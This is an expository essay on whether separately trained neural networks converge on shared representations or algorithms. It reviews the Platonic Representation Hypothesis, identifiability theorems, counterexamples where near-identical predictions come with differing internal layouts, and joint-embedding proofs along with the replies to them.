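# Do neural networks converge on one algorithm as their loss falls?

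## What it would mean for networks to share one algorithm

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Two networks trained separately often develop similar patterns of internal activity, even when their designs and data differ. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that researchers compared seven independently developed models of how atoms interact and found that the models organise atomic environments in much the same way.

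Huh, Cheung and colleagues conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their internal representations converge to a shared statistical model of reality. Some writers go further and expect capable systems to converge on one algorithm, meaning one sequence of steps. Others think many different inner workings produce equally good answers. They can point to small networks that do the same arithmetic by different means, and to birds and octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from that of mammals.

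Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the research community finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks it is wrong. He objects that the pictures and captions in the paper's main test carry nearly the same information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words.

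Networks can be the "same" in several senses, and these need to be distinguished before anyone can weigh the evidence, as the blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues. The essay also says that most disagreements in this literature are about which kind of sameness counts, and that few are about the facts. That goes too far, since researchers also disagree about a factual question, whether agreement on fine detail grows as models improve.

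### Networks, loss and representations

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear rule to the sum. One common rule, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer gives the output, for instance a probability for each of a thousand possible labels. The units between the input and the last layer are called hidden units.

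Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the correct answers and computes the loss, the number that training reduces. For models that predict probabilities, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This negative logarithm is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times. Cross-entropy depends only on the output probabilities, so two networks can have the same loss even if they compute those probabilities differently.

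To look inside a network, researchers feed it an input and record the activity of every unit in one layer. This list of numbers, a vector, is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Similar inputs tend to get nearby vectors. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a language model's vector for "dog" is closer to its vectors for "pet" and "furry" than to its vector for "molasses".

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that for machine-learning engineers a representation is simply an internal encoding that a model can use, whereas philosophers of mind also ask what determines its content. For example, if a horse in bad light produces the same internal state as a dog, they ask what makes that state stand for dogs rather than for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Measurements of convergence show which inputs a network treats as alike, but they don't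 determine what its internal states stand for.

### Four levels at which two systems can match

Programs can return the same answer using different algorithms. Suppose three programs each take a whole number n and return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The loop program starts at zero and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to n, holding the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The formula program computes n(n+1)/2, so for n = 100 it multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100, then halves it. The table program does no arithmetic and looks up row 100 in a table of sums worked out beforehand. All three return 5,050.

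The programs compute the same function, or mapping from inputs to outputs, for every input in the table. If the table stops at 100, they differ at 101, where the loop and the formula return 5,151 and the table returns nothing. Similarly, identical outputs on a sample of inputs do not prove that two neural networks compute the same function everywhere.

The programs differ in algorithm (the sequence of steps) and in representation (the internal state at a given point). Halfway through its run, the loop holds 1,275, a number that never appears when the formula is calculated.

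Two programs can share a representation but use different algorithms, though. One version of the formula program could compute 100 × 101 by long multiplication, and another could add up 101 copies of 100. Both would hold 10,100 just before the halving, so an observer who recorded only that moment would miss the difference in method. Programs can also share an algorithm but use different representations, as when one loop keeps its total in binary and another takes the same steps in decimal.

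The weights, the numbers that training sets, are the lowest level. They correspond to the text of the code in an ordinary program. Two programmers can write the same loop in two languages without sharing a line.

Anyone who claims that two networks share an algorithm has to say at what level of detail, because arithmetic alone doesn't settle it. For example, a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by counting down has running totals of 100, 199 and 297 on its way to 5,050. It runs the same algorithm as a loop that counts up if the algorithm is described as "add the numbers one at a time", but not if the description also specifies the order.

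In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr similarly distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. One of his examples was a cash register. At the first level, it performs addition, and the rules of addition explain why a shop would want it. At the second, it may store amounts as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as it goes. At the third, it may use gears or a chip.

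Function corresponds to the "what" in Marr's top level. Marr put representation and algorithm together because each constrains the other. For example, adding column by column suits Arabic numerals but hardly works with Roman ones. Separating the two is practical for neural networks because recording a layer's activity is easy, while tracing the steps that produce and use it is slow. Most of the evidence on convergence therefore concerns representations. Weights fit Marr's scheme less neatly, because they specify a computation, as code does, and the same weights can run on quite different chips.

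### Why comparing weights misleads

Weights are the easiest thing to compare, but comparing them entry by entry shows almost nothing about whether two networks share an algorithm. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units might compute a = ReLU(2x) and b = ReLU(−x), then output 3a + 5b. For x = 4, a is 8, b is 0 and the output is 24. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the incoming weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). Every entry has changed, but the network still carries out the same steps and gives the same output for every x, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

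A layer of m units can be ordered in m! ways (m × (m−1) × … × 1). For a layer of 96 units, that gives about 10^150 different sets of weights for the same computation. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made this point about reordering in *Convergent Learning* (2015). One practical consequence is that averaging the weights of two separately trained networks does not work well, though Li and colleagues suggested that matching up the units first might help. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak note in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) that plugging the early layers of one network directly into the later layers of another fails even when the two are identical apart from the order of their units. The order of units is also arbitrary for a language model's attention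 heads, which move information between positions in a text. Trott observes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer means nothing, although the layer it sits in may be meaningful.

Researchers can undo some of this by searching for the reordering that best aligns two networks. Huh and colleagues cite work in which networks of one architecture, once aligned this way, lie in the same low-loss region of weight space. This is evidence of similarity, but only between networks that share an architecture. Two networks with different numbers of layers and units have no corresponding weights to compare, so a general claim of convergence has to be about representations or algorithms.

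### From the same answers to the same algorithm

Between "these networks give the same answers" and "these networks run the same algorithm" lie several intermediate claims. In rising order of what they demand:

1. Same outputs. The networks agree on the inputs that somebody tried.
2. Shared coarse categories. Both networks put dogs, wolves and cats in one region and jellyfish somewhere else.
3. Shared neighbourhoods. Each item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. This is much stricter. Two networks can agree that dogs belong with other furry animals and still disagree about whether "dog" lies closer to "wolf" or to "cat".
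4. Shared geometry up to rotation. Every pair of items is equally similar in both networks. If f(x) is the vector that a network assigns to input x, the usual measure of similarity between two inputs is the inner product ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩. When all these products agree, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) carries one network's vectors exactly onto the other's.
5. Same algorithm. The networks go through corresponding steps, and each step has the same effect on the ones after it.

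Some of these claims imply others. Networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, because equal inner products mean equal distances, and networks that agree on neighbourhoods will mostly agree on coarse categories. But agreement on outputs does not imply any internal agreement, and networks whose geometry matches at one layer may still compute that layer differently and use it differently afterwards.

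Two networks can share a geometry without sharing units, since a rotation preserves the geometry but mixes all the units of a layer together. In *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) contrast the search for "Rosetta neurons", individual units in different vision models that respond to the same pattern, with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns only the similarities between inputs. Some tests are looser still and require only linear equivalence, meaning that an invertible linear map takes one representation to the other. Such a map can stretch some directions and squash others, so an item's nearest neighbours may differ between linearly equivalent representations.

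In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described what it would take to show the last claim on the list for networks that classify images. They looked for features, meaning directions in a layer's activity that respond to some property of the input, and for circuits, the groups of features and connecting weights that carry out a step of the computation. In one circuit, a curve-detecting unit receives positive weights, laid out along the shape of the curve, from earlier units tuned to similar orientations, and negative weights from units tuned to opposing ones. The researchers read this procedure off the weights, then set the weights by hand to follow it, and the handmade version largely mimicked the trained one.

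They also explained why correlated activity is weak evidence for a shared circuit. A unit that detects fur texture and a unit that detects whole dog bodies will both be active on most pictures of dogs, but a network would compute these two features in different ways. To show that a circuit recurs, researchers would have to find the same features in several layers of several models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Landau and Keren make a related philosophical argument that what an internal state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, which comparing similarities cannot reveal.

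Even when we know the circuits in two networks, we still have to decide how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that in language models of different sizes, the same algorithms tend to recur, as do the types of components that carry them out. Larger models tend to have larger circuits, and a circuit's size fluctuates considerably over training even while its algorithm stays the same. So networks can share an algorithm in this sense even if their circuits differ considerably.

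### Who claims what

The phrase "convergent learning" comes from Li and colleagues, who in 2015 trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent on held-out images. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Two networks thus shared a core of features, but each also had rarer features with no counterpart in the other. Groups of units often covered the same small subspace of activity without matching one to one. Agreement was therefore partial, even among networks with the same design and training data, where one would expect it most.

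Five years later Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Of the proposals described here, it comes closest to a claim about algorithms. They called it speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since they had found only curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several vision architectures. They cared about the answer because it determines what kind of research is possible. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every model. If it mostly fails, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

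Bansal and colleagues described two extreme possibilities in 2021. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that perform equally well learn incompatible representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them. Their experiments, which joined parts of different networks, favoured the Anna Karenina scenario.

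The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also claims that the representation on which successful networks agree reflects the world behind the data. This is why Huh and colleagues emphasize comparing vision models with language models. Networks trained on the same images might agree only because they learned the same quirks of those images, but this is much less plausible when one was trained only on images and the other only on text. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agree more, though the agreement was far from complete. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the 2015 paper on convergent learning, remains doubtful of any single theory and told Quanta Magazine that the answers "are going to be complicated".

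Huh and colleagues do not claim that networks converge on a single algorithm. They come closest in a mathematical argument about contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. They suggest that such learners may amount to one simple rule, which is to find vectors whose similarity equals how much more often than chance two things occur together. This rule describes the finished representation but not the steps by which a trained network computes its vectors.

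Training networks with the same recipe doesn't guarantee that they will execute the same procedure. Li's four networks were trained with one recipe and still differed in some of what they learned. The people who defend the claim of one algorithm do so mainly on internet forums about AI. Some of them argue that the past decade of deep learning has shown that architecture matters little compared with data and computing power, and that everything that works is a minor variant of one approach. They may be right, but their argument is about the training recipe.

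*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post, makes a different argument. It says that a few simple requirements on sound reasoning single out the axioms of probability theory, so anything that reasons correctly would have to implement them. It infers that the mathematical structure of reality may allow only one implementation of some capabilities. This inference confuses two of the levels above. The axioms constrain the function by limiting which degrees of belief are consistent with each other, but they don't determine how a program computes it. One program can reach the right probability by going through every possible case and another by using a shortcut formula, just as the loop and the formula both reach 5,050.

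## What low loss fixes inside a network and what it leaves free

Training directly constrains only a network's outputs. Whether good outputs also determine what happens inside the network is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the layer and on how closely the outputs match.

### What the minimum of the loss determines

Write p(y|x) for the true probability of answer y given input x, and q(y|x) for the probability that a model assigns to it. The model's loss on one example is −log q(y|x). Adding and subtracting log p(y|x) splits it in two:

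−log q(y|x) = −log p(y|x) + log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Averaged over the data, the first term is the entropy of the answers, the average surprise of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. No model can change it. The average of the second term is the KL divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So:

expected cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL divergence

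Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase three times in four, and "coffee" follows it the rest of the time. The entropy of the next word is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 bits is KL divergence. It can remove those 0.19 bits only by giving "tea" a probability of 3/4 and "coffee" a probability of 1/4.

Reaching the minimum therefore fixes a model's predictions on every input that occurs in the data. Above the minimum, models with the same loss can make quite different predictions. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.92, for example, also has a loss of about 1 bit, but it is overconfident where the other model is underconfident. Moreover, the decomposition applies to the expected loss over the whole data distribution, and a network that has memorised its training examples can have a low loss on them and a high loss on other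 data.

### Identical predictions and the final layer

Most classifiers and language models compute probabilities in the same way. The network converts the input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, its final representation. Each possible answer y has a vector g(y) of the same length. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the answer's score, or logit. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated logits to give probabilities that add up to one.

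Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models predict the same distribution for every input, their final representations are linearly equivalent, provided that the answers are varied enough. The proof is short. Take two answers, a and b. Models that agree on all probabilities agree on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b. The softmax sum cancels from this ratio, and the logarithm of what remains is the difference between two logits. If one model has vectors f and g and the other has f′ and g′, then:

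(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

This is one linear equation relating f(x) to f′(x), so M pairs of answers give M equations. With the differences as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′, the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The same linear map works for every x.

The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible. The M differences must therefore point in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 possible answers. A model that tells cats from dogs using a two-dimensional f(x) fails the condition. It has only one difference, g(cat) − g(dog), and only the part of f(x) along that direction affects the prediction. The other part could encode unrelated information, such as the time of day, or no information.

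GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses roughly a thousand dimensions to choose among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has more than enough possible answers. But that doesn't guarantee that enough of their vectors are independent, so *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats diversity as a condition on the model, requiring that its final layer have, in a certain sense, full rank.

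Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the final representation, and linear equivalence does not preserve nearest neighbours. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, describe extending the theorem to earlier layers as an open problem. The two networks may have different architectures and compute f by different steps.

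### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained networks almost never predict exactly the same probabilities, so in practice it matters whether nearly identical predictions force nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two networks' predictions does not guarantee this.

Four classes and two dimensions are enough to show why. Suppose the first model represents every picture of a cat by the point (1, 1), every dog by (−1, 1), every truck by (−1, −1) and every ship by (1, −1). These are the corners of a square. Let g(y) be five times the corner that belongs to class y. A cat picture then gets a logit of 10 for "cat", 0 for the two neighbouring corners and −10 for the opposite one. The loss is log(1 + 2e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻²⁰), or about 0.00009 in natural-logarithm units. In the second model, cats and dogs have exchanged corners, in both f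 and g. The two models predict the following for a cat picture:

| Answer | First model: logit | First model: probability | Second model: logit | Second model: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.99991 | 10 | 0.99991 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0.000045 |
| Ship | 0 | 0.000045 | −10 | 0.000000002 |
| Truck | −10 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 0.000045 |

The models have the same loss because every picture still has one matching corner, two neighbouring corners and one opposite corner. They differ only in which wrong answer is least likely, and the KL divergence between them is about 10e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00045.

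Yet no linear map turns one layout into the other. In the first model, the vectors for cat and truck add up to zero. A linear map would keep that sum at zero, but in the second model the vectors are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to (−2, 0). The best linear map recovers the vertical coordinate perfectly and the horizontal one not at all. Lengthening the g vectors until the logits are 20, 0, 0 and −20 reduces the KL divergence to about 0.00000004 but leaves the layouts unchanged.

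This is consistent with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which requires exact equality. Their proof relies on probability ratios, including ratios between answers to which a model gives almost no probability. For a cat picture, the first model makes "ship" about 22,000 times likelier than "truck", and the second model reverses this ratio. KL divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the answer, so this one barely affects it.

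Nielsen and colleagues proved the general result for any number of answers above M and any tolerance, however small. In one simulation, they lengthened the g vectors until the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means they are linearly equivalent and 0 means they have no linear relation.

The square works as a counterexample because four classes cannot all be equally far apart in two dimensions. In three dimensions they could sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where all corners are equally far apart and swapping two of them is just a reflection. Nielsen and colleagues needed a different construction for that case. In a language model with 50,000 tokens and a thousand dimensions, some tokens must be closer together than others.

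It is less clear how often training produces mismatches like this. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final representation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class formed a cluster, and trucks were regularly beside automobiles. But in one network the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, close to the 0.5 for the two squares.

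So trained networks with equal loss can have different layouts. But the experiment is weak support for the stronger claim about nearly identical predictions. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions differed considerably, like those of the two tea-and-coffee models. Placing ten classes in two dimensions also leaves many arbitrary choices about which clusters end up adjacent. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

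### Measures of closeness that do give a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for a distance between predictions that does limit how much the representations can differ. Their log-likelihood variance distance compares log-probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, and takes the largest discrepancy, so disagreements about unlikely answers count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores differences a linear map can remove.

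This guarantee is valid but loose. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, which gives a bound of 6.2 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. With a thousand dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to exclude anything.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. A small logit distance again implies nearly linear equivalence. The distance is about 14 for the two squares, so it clearly reflects the exchange of cats and dogs, which barely affects KL divergence. KL divergence can bound the logit distance only if every answer always has probability at least τ, and the bound then grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and usually far smaller, so the bound is of little practical use.

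The choice of measure matters for distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on artificial data and images, students trained to match logits instead kept more of the teacher's linear structure, including concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained on KL divergence could lose these concepts even when they matched the teacher's predictions.

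### Hidden layers in the simplest networks

For layers before the last, the most complete analysis covers networks much simpler than real ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation h, then multiply h by W₂ to get the output. Because there is no non-linear step in between, the whole network multiplies the input by a single matrix, W₂W₁. Braun and colleagues worked out every pair of matrices W₁ and W₂ that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a given training set.

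In a two-layer linear network, infinitely many pairs of weight matrices W₁ and W₂ give the same product W₂W₁, because replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. The hidden representation h becomes Qh, which generally changes the similarities between inputs unless Q is a rotation or a reflection. The first layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as the second layer cancels it. Two networks can therefore compute the same function when one hidden layer holds information that the other has discarded, and those layers are not even linearly equivalent.

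To show how much freedom low loss leaves, Braun and colleagues took a task in which a network has to place items in a hierarchy, and chose optimal weights for which the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between these vectors don't reflect the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call such a representation task-agnostic. Conversely, networks with identical hidden layers can compute different functions, because their second layers can differ.

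In these networks, robustness to noise in the weights rules out task-agnostic solutions, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Suppose a network with one hidden unit multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the task is to multiply by 4. Any a and b with ab = 4 will do, and all such pairs multiply noise in the input by 4. But if a and b themselves have small independent errors with variance σ², the expected squared error in the output for an input of 1 is about (a² + b²)σ². That is 8σ² when both are 2, but 17σ² when a is 1 and b is 4. The error is smallest only when a and b are both 2 or both −2.

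In the general case, weight noise adds an expected loss that grows with the size of the hidden activity and of the second layer's weights. All the networks that minimise this loss share one pattern of similarities between training inputs, which depends only on the training data. Networks with the smallest possible weights also share a single pattern, but it generally differs from the first. Braun and colleagues call both kinds of representation task-specific, so two networks can have task-specific representations and still match imperfectly.

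Some of this also applies to non-linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training set stayed the same. Changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing connections, also produced task-agnostic similarities. The expanded networks were more sensitive to noise in their weights than the original, although duplicating units did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

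These results show which solutions exist but not which ones training produces. The original digit network, trained from small random weights, had a task-specific representation before anyone altered it. Training may therefore tend to produce such solutions even without weight noise, perhaps through a bias towards simple ones.

### Why images and text might give the same geometry

So far both networks have had the same inputs and the same possible answers. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also covers networks trained on different kinds of data, and the mathematics for that case depends on an assumption about how the data relate to the world.

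Huh and colleagues imagine a world made of a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner has to distinguish pairs of photographs from nearby moments (positive pairs) from pairs drawn independently (negative pairs).

Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing photographs a and b as a positive pair, and let P(a) and P(b) be their overall frequencies. If positive and negative pairs are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a and b are a positive pair are P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)). The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If a makes up 10 percent of all photographs, b makes up 5 percent, and the two form 2 percent of positive pairs, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39.

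The learner computes its log-odds from the inner product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ plus an offset. As with any cross-entropy loss, the minimum fixes the predictions, which here means the log-odds. At the optimum, therefore:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = pointwise mutual information of a and b + a constant

This determines more than the theorem about softmax models, because here the same function f appears on both sides of the inner product. It also requires the world to be smooth enough that vectors with these inner products exist.

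A second learner, trained on sentences, does the same with the sentences' frequencies. Since photographs and sentences both correspond one-to-one with events, two sentences occur together exactly as often as the matching photographs, so the two learners end up with the same table of inner products, apart from a constant. Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They got roughly the same layout of colours from statistics of which colours occur together in images as from language models trained only on text, and both layouts resembled human judgements of colour similarity.

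The argument fails when one sentence fits several events. Suppose a dog on a beach, a dog on a sofa and a view of the sea each make up 10 percent of events. The beach dog and the sea form 4 percent of positive pairs, and the sofa dog and the sea form 0.2 percent. For photographs, the pointwise mutual information with the sea is log 4 = 1.39 for the beach dog and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the sofa dog. If both dogs are captioned "a dog", they become a single item in the text data, with a frequency of 20 percent, and this item forms 4.2 percent of pairs with the sea. Its pointwise mutual information with the sea is log 2.1 = 0.74. No rotation can make the text and photograph representations match, because text has one value for the two dogs and photographs have two different values.

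Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that words cannot convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit how closely their representations can agree. This is plausible but still a conjecture, and it concerns the cases that matter most, because real captions always leave things out.

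### A theorem for joint-embedding models

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun proved a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures. These networks learn to give similar vectors to both members of a positive pair. A second part of the loss prevents them from giving every input the same vector. In the version they analyse most fully, this part requires each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others.

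The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, in which every observation reveals the exact state. Two networks train separately, one on images and one on text, and both reach the lowest possible loss. If their positive pairs link the same states with the same frequencies, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two representations are the same up to a single rotation. The proof relabels each photograph or caption with the state it shows, which makes the two training problems identical, so they have the same solutions.

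The main difficulty is the uniqueness assumption. The states can be treated as nodes of a graph, with heavier links between states that form positive pairs more often. A network with k outputs learns the k patterns that vary least across the heavy links. If the next pattern varies exactly as little as the k-th, two networks may learn different patterns. Uniqueness therefore requires a spectral gap, which is a clear difference between how much the k-th pattern varies and how much the next one does.

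Balestriero and LeCun call views good when they are separate observations, such as two people's captions of one scene, and bad when they are altered copies of a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden. Altered copies of a caption share its wording as well as its scene, so the network may use some of its dimensions to encode the wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in a photograph.

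This also gives a possible explanation of why language models come to agree with vision models so slowly. If h(c) is the vector for the text so far and w(v) is the vector for token v, the loss for the next token y is:

−h(c)·w(y) + log Σᵥ exp(h(c)·w(v))

The first term pulls the text towards its continuation, as in a joint-embedding model, and the second prevents collapse. The positive pair is a passage and the token that follows it in the same document, so both carry the author's style. Descriptions of the same scene in separate documents are connected only when the same token happens to follow them, and common tokens such as "the" also connect descriptions of unrelated scenes. A language model would therefore need a lot of text to link the right descriptions. Balestriero and LeCun present this explanation as a heuristic, because their theorems do not strictly cover next-token prediction.

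They tested it with text networks of 109 million parameters, trained on the descriptions of web images. They compared each network with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, by measuring how often the two models' nearest neighbours matched. The good-view network reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. A next-token network of the same size, trained on text from the same collection, reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many. The true ratio might be smaller, since they did not score the next-token network earlier in its training.

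A separate experiment on human-written captions supports the proposed mechanism. By the paper's measure, the scene accounted for 80 percent of the good-view network's main dimensions, compared with 61 percent for the network trained on next-token prediction. Giving the next-token network two captions of the same image at once barely helped.

However, the comparison is less favourable to the theory than the 42-fold figure suggests. To construct good views, someone must know which texts describe the same scene. In the web data, an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the text already contained information from the images. In a smaller experiment, replacing these two captions with paraphrases by a model that saw only text reduced the overlap from 0.107 to 0.060. The researchers also acknowledge that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's assumptions.

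Two replies in November 2026 challenged how widely the theorem applies. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) considers the case where both members of a pair show exactly the same state. The graph then has no links between different states, so there is no spectral gap. For example, with three equally common scenes and a network with one output, one solution gives the scenes values in the proportions 1, −1 and 0, and another gives 1, 1 and −2. Both solutions have the lowest possible loss because they assign equal values to any two views of the same scene. But the first two scenes are at opposite extremes in one solution and have the same value in the other.

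Unless a network has nearly as many dimensions as there are states, the theorem therefore requires pairs that link different but related states. The formal statement allows such pairs, but the paper usually describes good views as two observations of one scene, which do not provide these links. Ambiguous captions could link different scenes, but they would violate the assumption that every observation reveals the state. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better views improve alignment, but objects that the theorem does not explain the results.

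*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) examines the loss that the experiments actually used, which pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution. A network that encodes only the scene produces one point per scene, and a few isolated points fit a bell curve badly. If the network also encodes irrelevant variation, the points spread out and fit better. Xu constructed cases in which the better fit lowers the loss more than encoding the variation raises it, so every optimal network keeps some of the variation, even with good views.

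Xu also compared the two kinds of training on a small artificial task where the next token depended partly on details that varied between views of the same scene. The joint-embedding network matched the scene far more closely, but its predictions were worse by 0.29 natural-logarithm units per token. In a smaller check where the token did not depend on those details, the ranking reversed. If real text resembles the first case, some of the gap between language and vision models will remain at any scale, because predicting a writer's next word requires information about the writer that no photograph of the scene contains.

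## Whether varied data and tasks force models to agree

Networks can reach low loss with very different internals, so if separately trained networks still become similar, something besides low loss must be the cause. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures toward similarity: the number of tasks a model has to solve, the model's size, and training's tendency to produce simple solutions. Each argument depends on a premise that can fail, and experiments on small networks have begun to show when these premises hold.

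### More tasks, fewer solutions

A model that must perform two tasks can use only the representations that allow good performance on both. Adding more tasks can shrink this set of representations but never enlarge it. Huh and colleagues treat each training example as the same kind of constraint, so more data has the same effect as more tasks. They also regard next-word prediction as many tasks in one. Continuing a recipe, for instance, takes different knowledge from continuing a court ruling.

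Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins described a similar idea in 2024, which they called the contravariance principle. They argued that for networks of a given size, solutions to a hard task differ less from one another than solutions to an easy one.

But ruling out solutions doesn't always leave the remaining ones closer together. Suppose ten solutions lie at positions 1 to 10 on a line, and a new task rules out all but 1 and 10. The average distance between two different solutions rises from about 3.7 to 9.

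The two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied are a less artificial example. Each new task adds a row to the second weight matrix, but the second layer can still undo any invertible change to the hidden layer, however many rows it has. New tasks can force the hidden layer to keep more information about the input, until every solution is linearly equivalent to every other. After that, more tasks don't constrain the hidden layer any further, and an item's nearest neighbours there may still differ between networks.

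The argument also depends on the tasks differing from each other, since a near-copy of an old task rules out almost no further solutions. And the models must be trained on the same tasks, or at least on tasks that require the same knowledge. Two models trained on many tasks, but different ones, could each have very few possible solutions and none in common. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may share little.

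### Larger models and simpler fits

The capacity argument is based on the assumption that one representation is best for a given training objective. Small models may be unable to express it, and those with different designs will learn different approximations. Larger models are more likely to reach it. Similarly, a program that can draw only one straight line and a program that can draw only two flat steps will miss a parabola in different ways. If the first can use a hundred line segments and the second a thousand steps, both drawings will look like the parabola.

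The two programs still draw the curve in different ways, and large networks with the same predictions can also differ internally. Size can bring representations together only if the best representation is unique, at least up to rotation, and training finds it. The theorem about joint-embedding models had to assume this uniqueness. Size can also work against agreement, because a larger network can compute the same predictions in more ways.

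Huh and colleagues recognise this last problem and offer simplicity bias as the answer: training seems to favour simple ways of fitting the data. Engineers sometimes encourage this with a penalty such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, but it also happens without one. Huh and colleagues conjecture that the bias grows stronger with model size, so large models would end up with a small set of simple solutions.

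This works only if the same things are simple for different models, and architecture affects that. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can easily detect local patterns. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the image as early as its first layer. Simplicity can also mean several things within one architecture. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, requiring small weights generally favoured a different geometry from requiring robustness to weight noise.

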